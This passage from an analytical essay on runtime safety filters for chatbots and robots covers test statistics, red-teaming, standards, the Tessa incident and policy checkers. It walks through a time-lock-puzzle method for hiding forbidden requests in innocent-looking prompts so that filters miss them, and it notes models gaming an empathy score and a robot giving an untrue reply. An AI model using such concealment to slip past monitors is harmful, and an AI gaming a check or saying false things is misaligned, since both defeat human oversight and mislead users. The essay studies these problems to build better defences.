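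The Safety Net agrees with the original table at every point, so it repeats any bad advice in the table. The check does not cover situations between points. An earlier study covered whole regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and one moment of the encounter. In Christensen and colleagues' horizontal version, both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. The tables for the full system are up to 10,000 times larger, so it is uncertain whether the method would still fit in a real cockpit.

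### What a run of successful tests shows

For most learned filters, developers have to rely on a sample of cases. Suppose a filter passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If a filter completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its developers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.3%. If the rate were higher, 1,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

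By the rule, twenty robot runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%. To support aviation's standard of one failure in a billion flight hours, a filter would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

Trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Auto GCAS's 1,670 test pull-ups without a failure suggest an upper limit of about 0.18% on its failure rate, but they took place on only 103 flights. If the most likely fault is one that lasts a whole flight, such as a badly calibrated sensor, then 103 is the better count and the limit rises to about 2.9%. Similarly, a thousand prompts that software made by rewording fifty originals may provide little more evidence than fifty trials.

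Future cases must resemble the tests too. A chat filter that passed 1,000 questions in English could still fail on most questions in Welsh.

### When an opponent chooses the cases

The 0.3% limit does not cap the success rate of an attacker who adapts. Suppose one wording in a million gets a forbidden request past a filter. A test with 1,000 random wordings has a 0.1% chance of finding it. An attacker whose software tries 100,000 wordings a day would find one in about ten days on average, and could then reuse it and share it. From then on, the attacker's success rate would be close to 100%, even though the test result was correct.

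Developers therefore pay people to attack the filter, a practice called *red-teaming*. A successful attack proves a weakness exists and usually shows how to fix it, but a failed one shows only that those testers didn't find a way through with the time and tools they had. More skilled testers may still succeed, as they did against Anthropic's cascade. A red-team report is most useful when it includes the attackers' hours, skills and access, so readers can compare them with the attackers they worry about.

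A robot's safety proof can cover an opponent who adapts, because reachability analysis already treats the disturbance as an opponent. If the proof covers any push of up to 10 newtons, it holds whether the push comes from the wind or from someone who has studied the robot for a year. To get around the proof, an opponent has to break the model's assumptions by pushing harder or deceiving the sensors. Chat filters have no comparable limit on what a person might write, which is perhaps the main reason the evidence that they work is weaker.

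### Trial runs on live traffic

Before a filter starts blocking, developers can run it on real traffic without acting on its results, to measure how often it would intervene. If it flags 500 of a million exchanges, the flag rate is 0.05%, with a margin of error of about 0.004 percentage points. Reviewers can also read the 500 flagged exchanges and count the false alarms. Testing on real traffic usually gives a better estimate of what ordinary users will experience than testing with invented prompts.

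A trial run provides much less information about the harm the filter misses. Suppose two harmful exchanges in every million get past it. Reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million randomly chosen unflagged exchanges to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Reading only those that scored just below the threshold is quicker, but reviewers would then miss attacks that the filter scored as completely harmless.

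A trial run without blocking can't show how people will react once blocking starts. An innocent user may reword a blocked question several times, and an attacker will learn from each refusal. The trial also can't show which tasks will fail when the filter pushes a robot arm off its usual path.

### Two filters that miss the same things

Developers often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 5% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past both is

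0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

But some attacks are hard for any classifier. If the second filter misses 60% of the attacks that the first one missed, the share is

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%

Twelve times as many attacks now get past both filters, although each filter still misses 5% when tested alone. The second filter now removes only 40% of the attacks that pass the first, instead of 95%.

Two filters are likely to share mistakes if developers used the same training examples, base model or list of rules for both. A robot's monitor and backup controller have this problem if both rely on one camera. Filters that use different kinds of evidence should share fewer mistakes. For example, a check on a refund's amount doesn't depend on how persuasive the customer's message was, so it will probably catch cases that fool a text classifier.

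To measure how often a second filter misses attacks that got past the first, developers have to test it on those attacks. If the first filter misses 5% of attacks, it would miss about 50 out of 1,000, and the second might miss 30 of those, or 60%. With only 50 attacks, the margin of error on that 60% is about 14 percentage points either way. If the first filter misses one attack in 10,000, developers would need half a million attacks to collect the same 50 failures. Multiplying the two filters' separate miss rates requires far fewer tests, but it can easily give a figure that is far too low. An attacker who knows about both filters will also look for attacks that both miss.

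### What safety standards ask

*Functional safety* is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Hess and colleagues compared the main standards in this field with how safety filters work. IEC 61508 is the most general. ISO 26262 applies it to faults in road vehicles, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see through fog. All of them require developers to identify hazards and show that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

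Hess and colleagues express the risk as a product:

risk = R × P(critical event) × P(loss of control) × P(severe harm)

R is how often the machine behaves hazardously, and each probability depends on the step before it. Suppose a delivery robot steers wrongly once in 1,000 hours. Someone is in its path one time in ten, the robot fails to avoid that person half the time, and a fifth of the collisions cause severe injury. The result is one severe injury per 100,000 hours. A filter mainly reduces the third factor, the chance of losing control. If it lowers this from one half to one in a hundred, the rate falls to one severe injury per 5 million hours.

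In theory, a filter with a proven safe set reduces that factor to zero, which makes the whole product zero. Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation, because real disturbances and measurements are never completely known. A filter also can't protect against a hazard that nobody identified, so developers still have to define the machine's operating conditions, list the hazards and show that the list is adequate.

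Safety standards encourage filters. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guidance document on AI and functional safety, recommends monitoring a learned component and switching to a backup when conditions differ from those its developers assumed. ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles, calls for logic that keeps the component within predefined limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, especially where a failure would be most serious. A chat system with one neural network as its monitor and another as its backup would fit these recommendations poorly.

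Aviation has a standard for the filter. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. A manufacturer can therefore use a base model that it can't fully verify, provided that it verifies the filter's components to the level of assurance set by the aircraft's safety assessment.

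Verifying a filter becomes difficult when it contains a neural network. Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers statistical testing insufficient because no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour for every input. In its guidance, EASA also asks for evidence that a learned component stays reliable throughout its operating conditions, including rare ones. Developers have shown that some learned components can meet conventional aviation standards up to level C, the middle of five levels of criticality. Above that level, developers need additional methods. A review that Christensen and colleagues cite found that no single method is enough at every level.

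ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is meant to fill this gap. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on computer hardware for neural networks, reports that regulators are expected to accept compliance with the standard as compliance with the coming rules. Christensen and colleagues still describe the standard as forthcoming.

It is not yet settled how much a filter reduces the work of certification. Testing a self-driving car to a commonly required level could take hundreds of millions of miles. Hess and colleagues expect filters to shorten such testing because one proof can cover a whole class of situations, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the saving. Proving the safe set can take as much effort as validating the base model. Their expectation seems justified for machines with few state variables, where the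 proof is manageable, but premature for other machines.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend leaving the filter out if a simple controller can do the job or engineers can test the existing one exhaustively. They point out that a filter adds cost, parts that can fail, evidence for the regulator to examine and new openings for an attacker.

### Hidden instructions and the limits of filtering

Better testing may never make some text filters reliable. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that for certain language models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve.

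A typical puzzle asks for the remainder when r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n. If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, someone who knows only these numbers has to square ten times, keeping the remainder at each step: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, and finally 16, which is the answer. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Because 7 and 11 are prime, only the remainder of 1,024 after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 matters. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t is enormous. As far as cryptographers know, extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

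The attack on the filter then works like this:

1. The attacker encrypts a forbidden request and locks the key in a puzzle. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the result looks like random bits.
2. The attacker turns the bits into an ordinary prompt. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices, such as "hello" or "hi", and the attacker lets the hidden bits make those choices.
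3. The language model works out the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The filter receives a prompt that looks like an innocent one. It could detect the request only by solving the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must be as hard as cryptographers believe, and the filter must be much faster than the model. The filter can query the model during training but cannot access its internals. It must also let most innocent prompts through, and these must vary enough to leave room for a hidden message. Finally, the model must decode such messages. Ball and colleagues build a model that does this and admit that its behaviour is contrived.

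Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that read the model's answers, even if the filter can do more computation than the model. In this result, the harm is locked in a puzzle. Neither the model nor the filter has a test for whether an answer is harmful, which only its effect on the world would reveal. Their example is a complicated business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

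Rewriting prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Paraphrasing would destroy many hidden messages, but a third result shows that some can survive if text can be watermarked in a way that withstands the same edits. Other versions of the theorem defeat even slow prompt filters, but only if the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which is right if "safe" means guaranteed for every possible model, including one built to cooperate with attackers. Their proof doesn't show that filters fail on the models people actually use, since nobody has shown that those models can solve time-lock puzzles hidden in greetings. In reply to such doubts, Ball and colleagues point to a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency, in which thieves took more than $60 million through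 a flaw that had once looked artificial. Attackers already get disguised answers from chatbots. These are far simpler than the ones in the proof, but they also exploit a filter that understands less than the model does.

The theorem does not rule out several kinds of filter. A linear probe, which reads the model's activations, could in principle detect the request after the model has decrypted it. A developer could also use a prompt filter as capable as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then trust the filter more than the model. A form with five fixed options leaves almost no room for a hidden message. If a concealed instruction tells a shop's agent to refund $5,000 on a $120 order, the agent still has to enter 5,000 in the amount field, where a one-line rule can block it.

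## Robot-style filters for sensitive conversation

A one-line rule can block a $5,000 refund because the harm is visible in a single field. When people talk to a machine about their feelings or abilities, the harm may be spread over twenty replies, each of which would pass a check. A tutor can reasonably tell a pupil that an answer is wrong, but after eight blunt corrections the pupil may give up. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that in education, therapy and care, safety is therefore a property of the whole exchange, and that a system has to enforce it during the conversation.

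### How conversations drift

Over a long conversation, a model can slip from tutor to friend, or dwell on a person's worries until they get worse. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024), in *More than Chit-Chat*, measured this kind of drift in small talk. Three volunteers held 150 conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, using a one-sentence prompt that asked for casual conversation. Two assistants rated every response on five-point scales. The models' wordiness and level of detail each rose by about 0.1 points per response, or about one point over ten responses, and their coherence fell at the same rate. Tone did not change measurably.

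But drift was the smaller part of the problem. On a wordiness scale where 5 means very wordy, the models averaged 4.55 and the volunteers averaged 1.23. If the rise was steady, the models' first replies already scored about 4.1, so a length limit on single replies would have caught most of the excess.

The volunteers' comments support the argument better. One felt that a model was leading the conversation "down a rabbit hole" by intensifying whatever mood the volunteer expressed. The model had responded to a remark about workload with sympathy and a question about what else was causing stress. That reply is reasonable, but a series of similar ones can keep someone talking only about stress. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a separate study of robot small talk, reports that some participants felt obliged to keep answering. One continued for nine turns, despite wanting to stop towards the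 end. People can feel this obligation even if none of the robot's replies is pushy.

Ramnauth and colleagues apply the robot filter's rule to conversation: a reply is allowed only if the conversation would stay in the safe set whatever the user writes next. Applied strictly, this would rule out every reply, because a user could react badly to any of them. The system would be unable to respond, just as a robot following the rule can get stuck in a crowd. Their working system therefore scores the proposed reply and the conversation so far instead.

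### The Grounded Observer

Ramnauth and colleagues call their filter the *Grounded Observer*. The base model drafts a reply, and a separate observer checks it before the user receives it:

1. *Feature extractors* turn the draft and the conversation into numbers, such as the length of the reply or how frustrated the user seems. An extractor can be a word counter, a sentiment scorer or another neural network.
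2. Rules, which the researchers call *overlays*, set limits on those numbers.
3. Each rule has a tolerance, which determines how far a reply may fall short. A strict rule has a tolerance close to zero.
4. If a reply falls short by less than the tolerance, the user still receives it, but the observer gives the base model advice for its next reply.
5. If the shortfall is larger, the base model has to write the reply again, with a note about what was wrong. The system can limit the number of attempts, or skip them and use a prepared fallback.

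Suppose an extractor estimates a user's frustration at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is high enough to activate a rule that replies must score at least 0.50 for empathy. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lowest score that passes is 0.45.

| Empathy score | Shortfall | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | None | Passes | Passes |
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Passes, with advice for the next reply | Rejected |
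| 0.21 | 0.29 | Rejected | Rejected |

This tolerance makes the filter more lenient, whereas a robot's safety buffer makes the robot more cautious. If a distance sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, engineers make the robot stop 5 centimetres earlier. With the conversational tolerance, a reply that deserves an empathy score of only 0.40 could pass if the scoring can be wrong by 0.05. For a critical rule, it would be safer to require 0.55 and allow no tolerance.

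An error in the frustration estimate can do more damage, because that estimate determines whether the rule applies. Suppose the threshold is 0.70. If the extractor misses a user's sarcasm and estimates their frustration at 0.65, a reply with no empathy will pass.

The observer can also reject a reply when the observer's confidence in its scores is too low or when two rules conflict. For example, a rule to acknowledge distress could easily conflict with a rule to keep replies short.

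Some rules can cover the conversation as a whole. Among possible extensions, Ramnauth and colleagues describe a tutoring system that keeps a running score n of how negative its recent turns have been, and calculates the margin

m = n_max − n

Suppose the limit n_max is 5. At a score of 1, the tutor may tell the pupil plainly that an answer is wrong. At 4, the margin is only 1, and the filter allows only gentle corrections. If the margin becomes very small, the tutor has to offer encouragement. Like a control barrier function, the rule becomes stricter near the edge of the safe set. It addresses drift more directly than a limit on single replies, but it remains a proposal.

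### Small talk with a robot

The 2024 study tested an early version of the observer, using one copy of GPT-3.5 as the base model and a second as the observer. Other software computed the features. It counted tokens, names, and descriptive words, and scored sentiment. It also measured how closely a reply resembled words such as "help" and "assist", because the models tended to offer assistance when people only wanted to chat.

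The same volunteers held 50 more conversations, in which the new system generated 250 replies. The observer flagged 120 of them, letting 106 through with advice for the next reply and requiring rewrites of the other 14. To keep the conversation moving, a random factor limited how often the observer required rewrites, and it could require at most three. This version therefore worked mainly by advising the base model, and it could not guarantee that it would stop every unsuitable reply.

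The coaching seemed to help. Replies became shorter, less detailed, more coherent and slightly more positive, and they resembled the volunteers' responses more consistently. These comparisons use each system's averages, so they don't show whether the remaining faults still grew from turn to turn.

Ramnauth and colleagues then put both systems on Jibo, an 11-inch tabletop robot. Twenty-five people aged 19 to 45 had three conversations with each version, in random order. Twenty-one were dissatisfied with the unfiltered model's replies, and one compared the experience to "speaking to a wall". Twenty-three described the replies from the version with the observer in terms such as "relevant" or "natural".

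The researchers then showed videos to 100 people online, who rated both versions on ten-point scales. The version with the observer scored 1.5 points higher for naturalness and 1.8 points higher for resembling casual chat. But all 100 watched the same five pairs of videos, so the result depends heavily on whether those pairs were typical.

The study did not compare the filter with a longer prompt. The unfiltered model's prompt asked only for a friendly companion who makes small talk. A longer one asking for brief, general replies without offers of help might have produced much of the same improvement, so the study can't establish how much of it required a filter.

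### Practising conversation at home

The second deployment used the observer in a robot that helps autistic adults practise small talk. In *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025) first surveyed 50 autistic adults online. Forty-eight wanted to improve skills central to small talk, and 39 wanted to get better at keeping a conversation balanced. Only ten had received formal training in casual conversation.

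The robot then ran training sessions in people's homes for a week without a researcher present. Each user chose a daily time, and the robot held several short conversations with them and gave feedback after each one. Participants enjoyed the training, became notably better at starting conversations and improved their eye contact.

These results are for the whole training programme. The observer, which filtered the robot's words, is unlikely to explain the better eye contact. That probably came more from practising with a robot that has a face and turns towards the user. The observer applied strict rules against abrupt changes of topic and emotionally intense language, and looser rules on pacing and repetition. It also had to keep the robot acting as a training partner, because a language model can easily start acting as a friend or an unqualified counsellor.

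Some checks determined whether the robot should speak at all. A camera counted the people in the room, and a sound classifier distinguished live conversation from a television. If several people were present and seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session. Ramnauth and colleagues report that not acting was often the system's most important safety behaviour. A filter that checked only finished sentences would have missed these situations, because even a polite greeting can interrupt a private conversation or embarrass someone in front of visitors.

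### Calming children at school

In the third deployment, a robot spent a month helping children calm down in a school's de-escalation room, where staff take pupils who have become overwhelmed in class. Ramnauth's *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy* places this work in New York City's public schools. The children were in kindergarten through fifth grade, roughly ages 5 to 11, and some had autism, attention disorders or post-traumatic stress disorder.

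The robot offered small talk, breathing exercises, activities that drew attention to the surroundings, and drawing or storytelling. Each activity had its own observer and rules. A higher-level observer decided whether to start, switch or stop an activity, or stay silent. For example, it could switch from conversation to breathing exercises if a child became fixated on one subject, or stop prompting if the child kept refusing to respond.

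The robot sometimes had to break rules of politeness, such as by interrupting a child who was stuck in a loop. It also had to limit its help, because extra information and questions can make things harder for someone already overwhelmed. The aim was to get the child back to class sooner, so a long and lively conversation could count as a failure.

Much of the robot's content followed templates, so the observers mainly controlled when it spoke and which activity it used. The deployment is therefore more relevant to filters that choose among prepared activities than to filters for open-ended chat. Ramnauth and colleagues say all three deployments show that the design can run in real settings, but acknowledge that the deployments don't prove it works better than other methods.

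Total use doesn't fill that gap. Ramnauth (2025), in *Designing, Developing, & Deploying Social Robots for Therapy*, counts 284 families and more than 3,000 sessions across five robot projects. But the total includes earlier projects, such as one for isolated children during the Covid-19 lockdown, and Ramnauth says that only the autism small-talk training and the school robot used language models for unscripted therapy. Most of the sessions may therefore not have involved the observer.

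### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Engineers can check a distance sensor with a tape measure, but they have no equivalent for a frustration score of 0.82. Without a true value to compare the score with, they also can't find its largest error and add a buffer for it, as a robot's designers can with a distance sensor. In *Affective Robots Need Therapy*, Bucci, Marino and Beschastnikh argue that if emotions are psychologically and socially constructed, as emotion researchers increasingly believe, then they are ambiguous and specific to each person. This casts doubt on whether rating scales or body sensors can measure them objectively.

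Even in text, people judge some features more reliably than others. In the small-talk study, the two assistants' agreement was 0.81 for brevity and 0.65 for coherence, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A rule about length therefore has a firmer basis than one about coherence. Empathy is probably even harder to judge, because the same sentence can comfort one person and irritate another.

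Predicting what happens next is also much harder in conversation. A robot's filter can calculate a stopping distance, but no reliable model predicts how a particular person will respond to a sentence. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest using a language model to simulate likely responses. In their example, someone tells a support chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the draft reply offers sympathy and suggests getting some rest. The reply might pass a tone check, but simulating the rest of the conversation could show the person moving closer to immediate danger. The observer would then reject the draft and start a crisis procedure.

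The example makes a good case for looking ahead, but a simple rule could handle it by starting the crisis procedure without any simulation, because the person's message is already a warning sign. Simulation would add more when no single message looks alarming, and its accuracy matters most in those cases. If the simulated users recover more easily than real ones, the filter will approve replies that leave real people worse off.

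People also disagree about what a conversational filter should prevent, whereas nobody disputes that a robot should avoid a wall. Ramnauth gives the example of a care robot that withholds the location of the car keys from a user with dementia, who might drive unsafely. Ramnauth regards this as protection, not deception, but the user or relatives might reasonably disagree. A designer can write a rule to withhold the location or to reveal it, but robotics has no method for deciding between them.

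A similar conflict can arise in trivial conversations. In *See You Later, Alligator*, a participant asked whether the robot was the one they had seen when walking past another building, and it replied, "Yes, that's likely me." The reply is brief, pleasant and relevant, so it would probably satisfy all the small-talk rules, which don't require it to be true. In the 2024 study, one online viewer mostly preferred the unfiltered robot because it behaved more like an object without feelings, so making a robot seem more human isn't an improvement for everyone.

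A conversation has no fallback as reliable as the robot's brakes. Silence can calm an overwhelmed child, but it can also leave someone who is in danger without help. The right fallback depends on the situation, so if the system has misread the person, the fallback may be wrong for the same reason as the original reply. Handing the conversation to a staff member avoids some of this difficulty, but only where one is available.

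The time a filter spends checking can itself change a conversation, whereas a filter that prevents collisions only has to finish in time for the robot to brake. In the small-talk study, people who noticed a delay found it "awkward" without the observer and "thoughtful" with the observer. In a school crisis, a child may take a late reply as a sign that the robot doesn't care.

Like two filters built on the same model, the observer and the base model may make the same mistakes, such as failing to recognise sarcasm. The small-talk study reduced this risk by using separate software for the features. But that software makes mistakes of its own. For example, a sentiment scorer might rate a cheerful reply too highly when the user has just been bereaved.

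Asking for rewrites can make such errors more likely to reach the user. Suppose every draft is unsuitable, and the observer wrongly approves 10% of unsuitable drafts. With one draft and three rewrites, and independent errors, the chance that one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, or 34%

Feedback should lower the risk by improving later drafts. But the base model may also learn from it which words raise the empathy score, and add "I understand how you feel" to a reply that is otherwise just as unhelpful. A fixed fallback avoids this because people can review it beforehand.

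### What approximate limits can still do

Ramnauth and colleagues concede most of these points. They acknowledge that the observer provides no absolute guarantee, that its rules may be incomplete or wrong, and that it can fail silently if it misreads the user's feelings or intentions. This position is more cautious than Ramnauth's earlier statement that the framework "enabled behavioral guarantees" in several deployments, and it fits the evidence better.

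They reply that robotics guarantees also depend on sensors and assumptions, and that the observer makes those assumptions explicit. If a robot trainer discourages its users, the developers can check whether it misread their mood, lacked a suitable rule or had a tolerance that was too generous. The developers can then change that part without retraining the base model. In the school system, they can also check whether the robot chose the wrong activity or carried out the right one badly.

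This is an advantage over a model whose behaviour depends entirely on its training, although people can inspect some parts of the observer more easily than others. A teacher can understand a limit of two questions in a row, but a minimum empathy score of 0.50 means little until developers show the teacher which replies score just above and below it. If teachers would reject many of the replies that pass, developers can raise the minimum, though this only adjusts the filter to those teachers' judgement.

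Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that their deployments used older models, but argue that more capable models need run-time limits even more because they can do more. That seems right for systems that can contact people or control devices. The argument is less convincing for small talk, where a newer model might keep its replies brief when asked, so the observer would add little.

The robotics design seems to transfer best when the system has only a few choices and can observe what it needs to choose between them. A home robot can skip a session whenever its camera detects visitors. A school robot with four activities can have a fixed list of permitted switches between them, much like a shield, and a rule that it must stop after three refusals. Developers could test these rules exhaustively, which they can't do for a rule that every reply must be kind, but they would still have to test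 separately how reliably the robot recognises a refusal.

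## Filters, rules and liability in health, finance and law

The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa could at first send only replies that people had written beforehand. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the design team, said the team chose this design because AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, the company running Tessa, added a feature in 2022 that could generate new answers.

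The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered the public a chatbot called Tessa. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. When she asked for more detail, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat at most 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA suspended Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

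A general guard model would probably have allowed this advice, since many diet programmes give it. The advice was dangerous because the people asking Tessa were likely to have eating disorders, so its filter needed a specification written for them.

Tessa's fixed list of replies had worked like a very strict filter, and the upgrade removed it. NEDA says nobody told it about the change, while Cass's chief executive says the change was part of NEDA's contract. Prewritten replies can be harmful too. In October 2022, Tessa urged the head of another eating-disorder organisation to choose fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Cass says that reply was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it.

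### A filter for the next Tessa

Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, propose a filter that would check each exchange in four steps:

1. A word gate looks for risky phrases in the user's message, such as "lose weight" or a number followed by "calories".
2. If the message passes, a language model writes an answer and then adds a verdict on whether the answer is safe. The user sees nothing yet.
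3. Software discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or if it can't read the verdict. This makes the filter fail-closed.
4. A final scan looks for forbidden words and numbers in the answer. If it finds any, the system refuses or hands the conversation to a person.

They tested several versions on 50 invented requests for diet advice or other content unsafe for people with eating disorders.

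| Protection | Requests blocked | Time | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict instructions in the prompt | 22% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Word gate | 52% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Separate model call to judge the answer | 100% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in one call | 100% | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The last two columns compare each version against using no protection. The table leaves out a version that checked the request instead of the answer, because Reddy and Reddy report 47 blocked requests for it in their text but 50 in their table.

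A filter that blocked every message would also score 100%. The researchers also ran 50 harmless prompts, but they report no false-block rate and acknowledge that their test doesn't estimate one. Even if real requests resembled the test prompts, 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Real requests are probably harder to catch, because another language model wrote the test prompts and most had a clear harmful intent.

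The single-call version uses less compute because the base model judges its own answer, but this also makes the model likely to approve its own mistakes. Reddy and Reddy recommend a judge from a different model family, but they used one small model for everything in their tests.

The simple word patterns they publish as examples would have caught the advice Maxwell received, which mentions a deficit and gives calorie numbers, but missed the snack advice, which does neither. The patterns would also block a user who writes "I ate 300 calories today and I feel guilty", and an answer that says "you don't need to restrict what you eat".

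The prototype also lacks the features that matter most in an emergency: working crisis detection, handover to a person and memory of earlier warning signs in the conversation. So the test supports the fairly narrow claim that checking answers catches many requests that a word list or a strict prompt misses.

### Checking an answer against written rules

A company that answers questions about its own policies can check for more than forbidden words. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a written policy into logic and then tests chatbot answers against it. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the method with a park that charges $50 for admission. These are the main rules:

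- Admission costs 25% less in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the charge with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 and come in packs of five.
- Using credits limits the discount to 25%.
- The visitor pays 10% tax on the total they spend.

A senior asks a chatbot whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and it wrongly answers no. Without credits, the price is $37.50 less 40%, plus $10, which comes to $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, so $35.40 is not enough. With credits, the discount is smaller and the charge is about $38.13 before tax. But the senior can buy 15 credits for $9, which cover $15 of the charge, and pay the remaining $23.13 in cash, so the total is about $35.34 with tax. Two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct.

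The tool finds the mistake in two stages. Language models first translate the exchange into premises P (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion C (entry isn't possible). A solver then compares them with the policy M:

- valid if M and P together imply C
- invalid if M and P together imply that C is false
- undecided if C could be true or false

The result here is undecided, and the solver returns one case with credits and one without. The chatbot can use both cases to correct its answer.

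The solver's reasoning is exact, but the translation may contain errors. To reduce these, the tool has three language models translate the exchange and by default accepts the result only if all three agree.

AWS (2025), in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, advertises its own figure of "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Its researchers published much weaker results from 1,689 checks on questions about public documents, using policies that no person had reviewed.

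| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, as a share of all checks | 10 of 1,689 (0.6%) |
| Approvals that were wrong | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Correct answers approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| All verdicts that were right | 42.4% |

An and colleagues emphasise the 99.4% "soundness" in the first row. They acknowledge that this measure rewards withholding approval, and a tool that approved nothing would score 100%. The second row matters more to a customer who receives an approved answer, and it shows that about one approval in 18 was wrong. A panel of three ordinary language models was wrong in 7.6% of its approvals but approved twice as many correct answers, so the gain from formal logic was fairly small in this test.

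The tool performed better after people spent several hours correcting the translation of an airline's refund policy into rules. It approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from two. The sample is small, and the reviewers had used some of the same tests while making their corrections.

The review also showed how easily a translation can lose an exception. The airline's policy states that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation treated the first rule as absolute, so it contradicted the exceptions. Some problems were in the policy itself. It offers refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who still took the flight qualify. A solver can't resolve that ambiguity, so the airline has to decide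 what the policy means.

*interwhen* (2026) describes a similar method that also relies on a person to confirm that the formal rules match the text and don't conflict. It gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) finds that formal rules still work well when a question is reworded, but help less with subjective policies, because the language model makes mistakes when it extracts the facts.

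AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, lists other limits. A "valid" verdict covers only facts for which the policy has a variable. If a school's rules accept late homework with a doctor's note, the tool may return "valid" for a pupil's plan to use a fake note, because no variable records whether a note is genuine. The tool only reports what it finds, so the developer has to write the code that withholds or corrects the answer. It can't start checking until the whole answer is available, and An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds.

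### Checking a document against its sources

Professionals often need to know whether a draft matches the case file, which is a different question from whether it follows a policy. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a checker built for an expert witness in Germany who writes reports on damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. A language model drafts each section from the expert's notes.

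Before the model writes anything, the checker makes sure the notes contain either the device's type, category and serial number, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If the notes contain neither set, the model doesn't start. This avoids some invented details because the model isn't asked for a draft it could only complete by making them up.

The checker then looks for claims in the draft that the notes don't support and for facts in the notes that the draft leaves out. It uses fixed rules to compare dates and serial numbers. The rules accept 3 November 2024 in a different format but reject a serial number in which the letter O has replaced a zero. It compares whole sentences by calculating how similar their meanings are.

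| Error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Required information missing from the notes | 100% |
| Altered dates, numbers or identifiers | 83% |
| Invented statements | 72% |
| Omitted statements | 65% |

The rules missed 17% of altered values even though comparing two serial numbers is exact, probably because the software's patterns for finding serial numbers in the text don't cover every form. Omitted statements were the hardest to detect because, unlike an invented sentence, an omission leaves nothing to examine and has to be inferred from the absence of anything similar in the draft.

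The expert finished three reports with the system about 30% faster than three comparable ones without it. Writing took half as long, but final review took twice as long. These figures are rough because they come from one person and six reports, but they suggest that the checker moved some of the work from writing to reviewing and that an expert was still needed.

### What a filter can test

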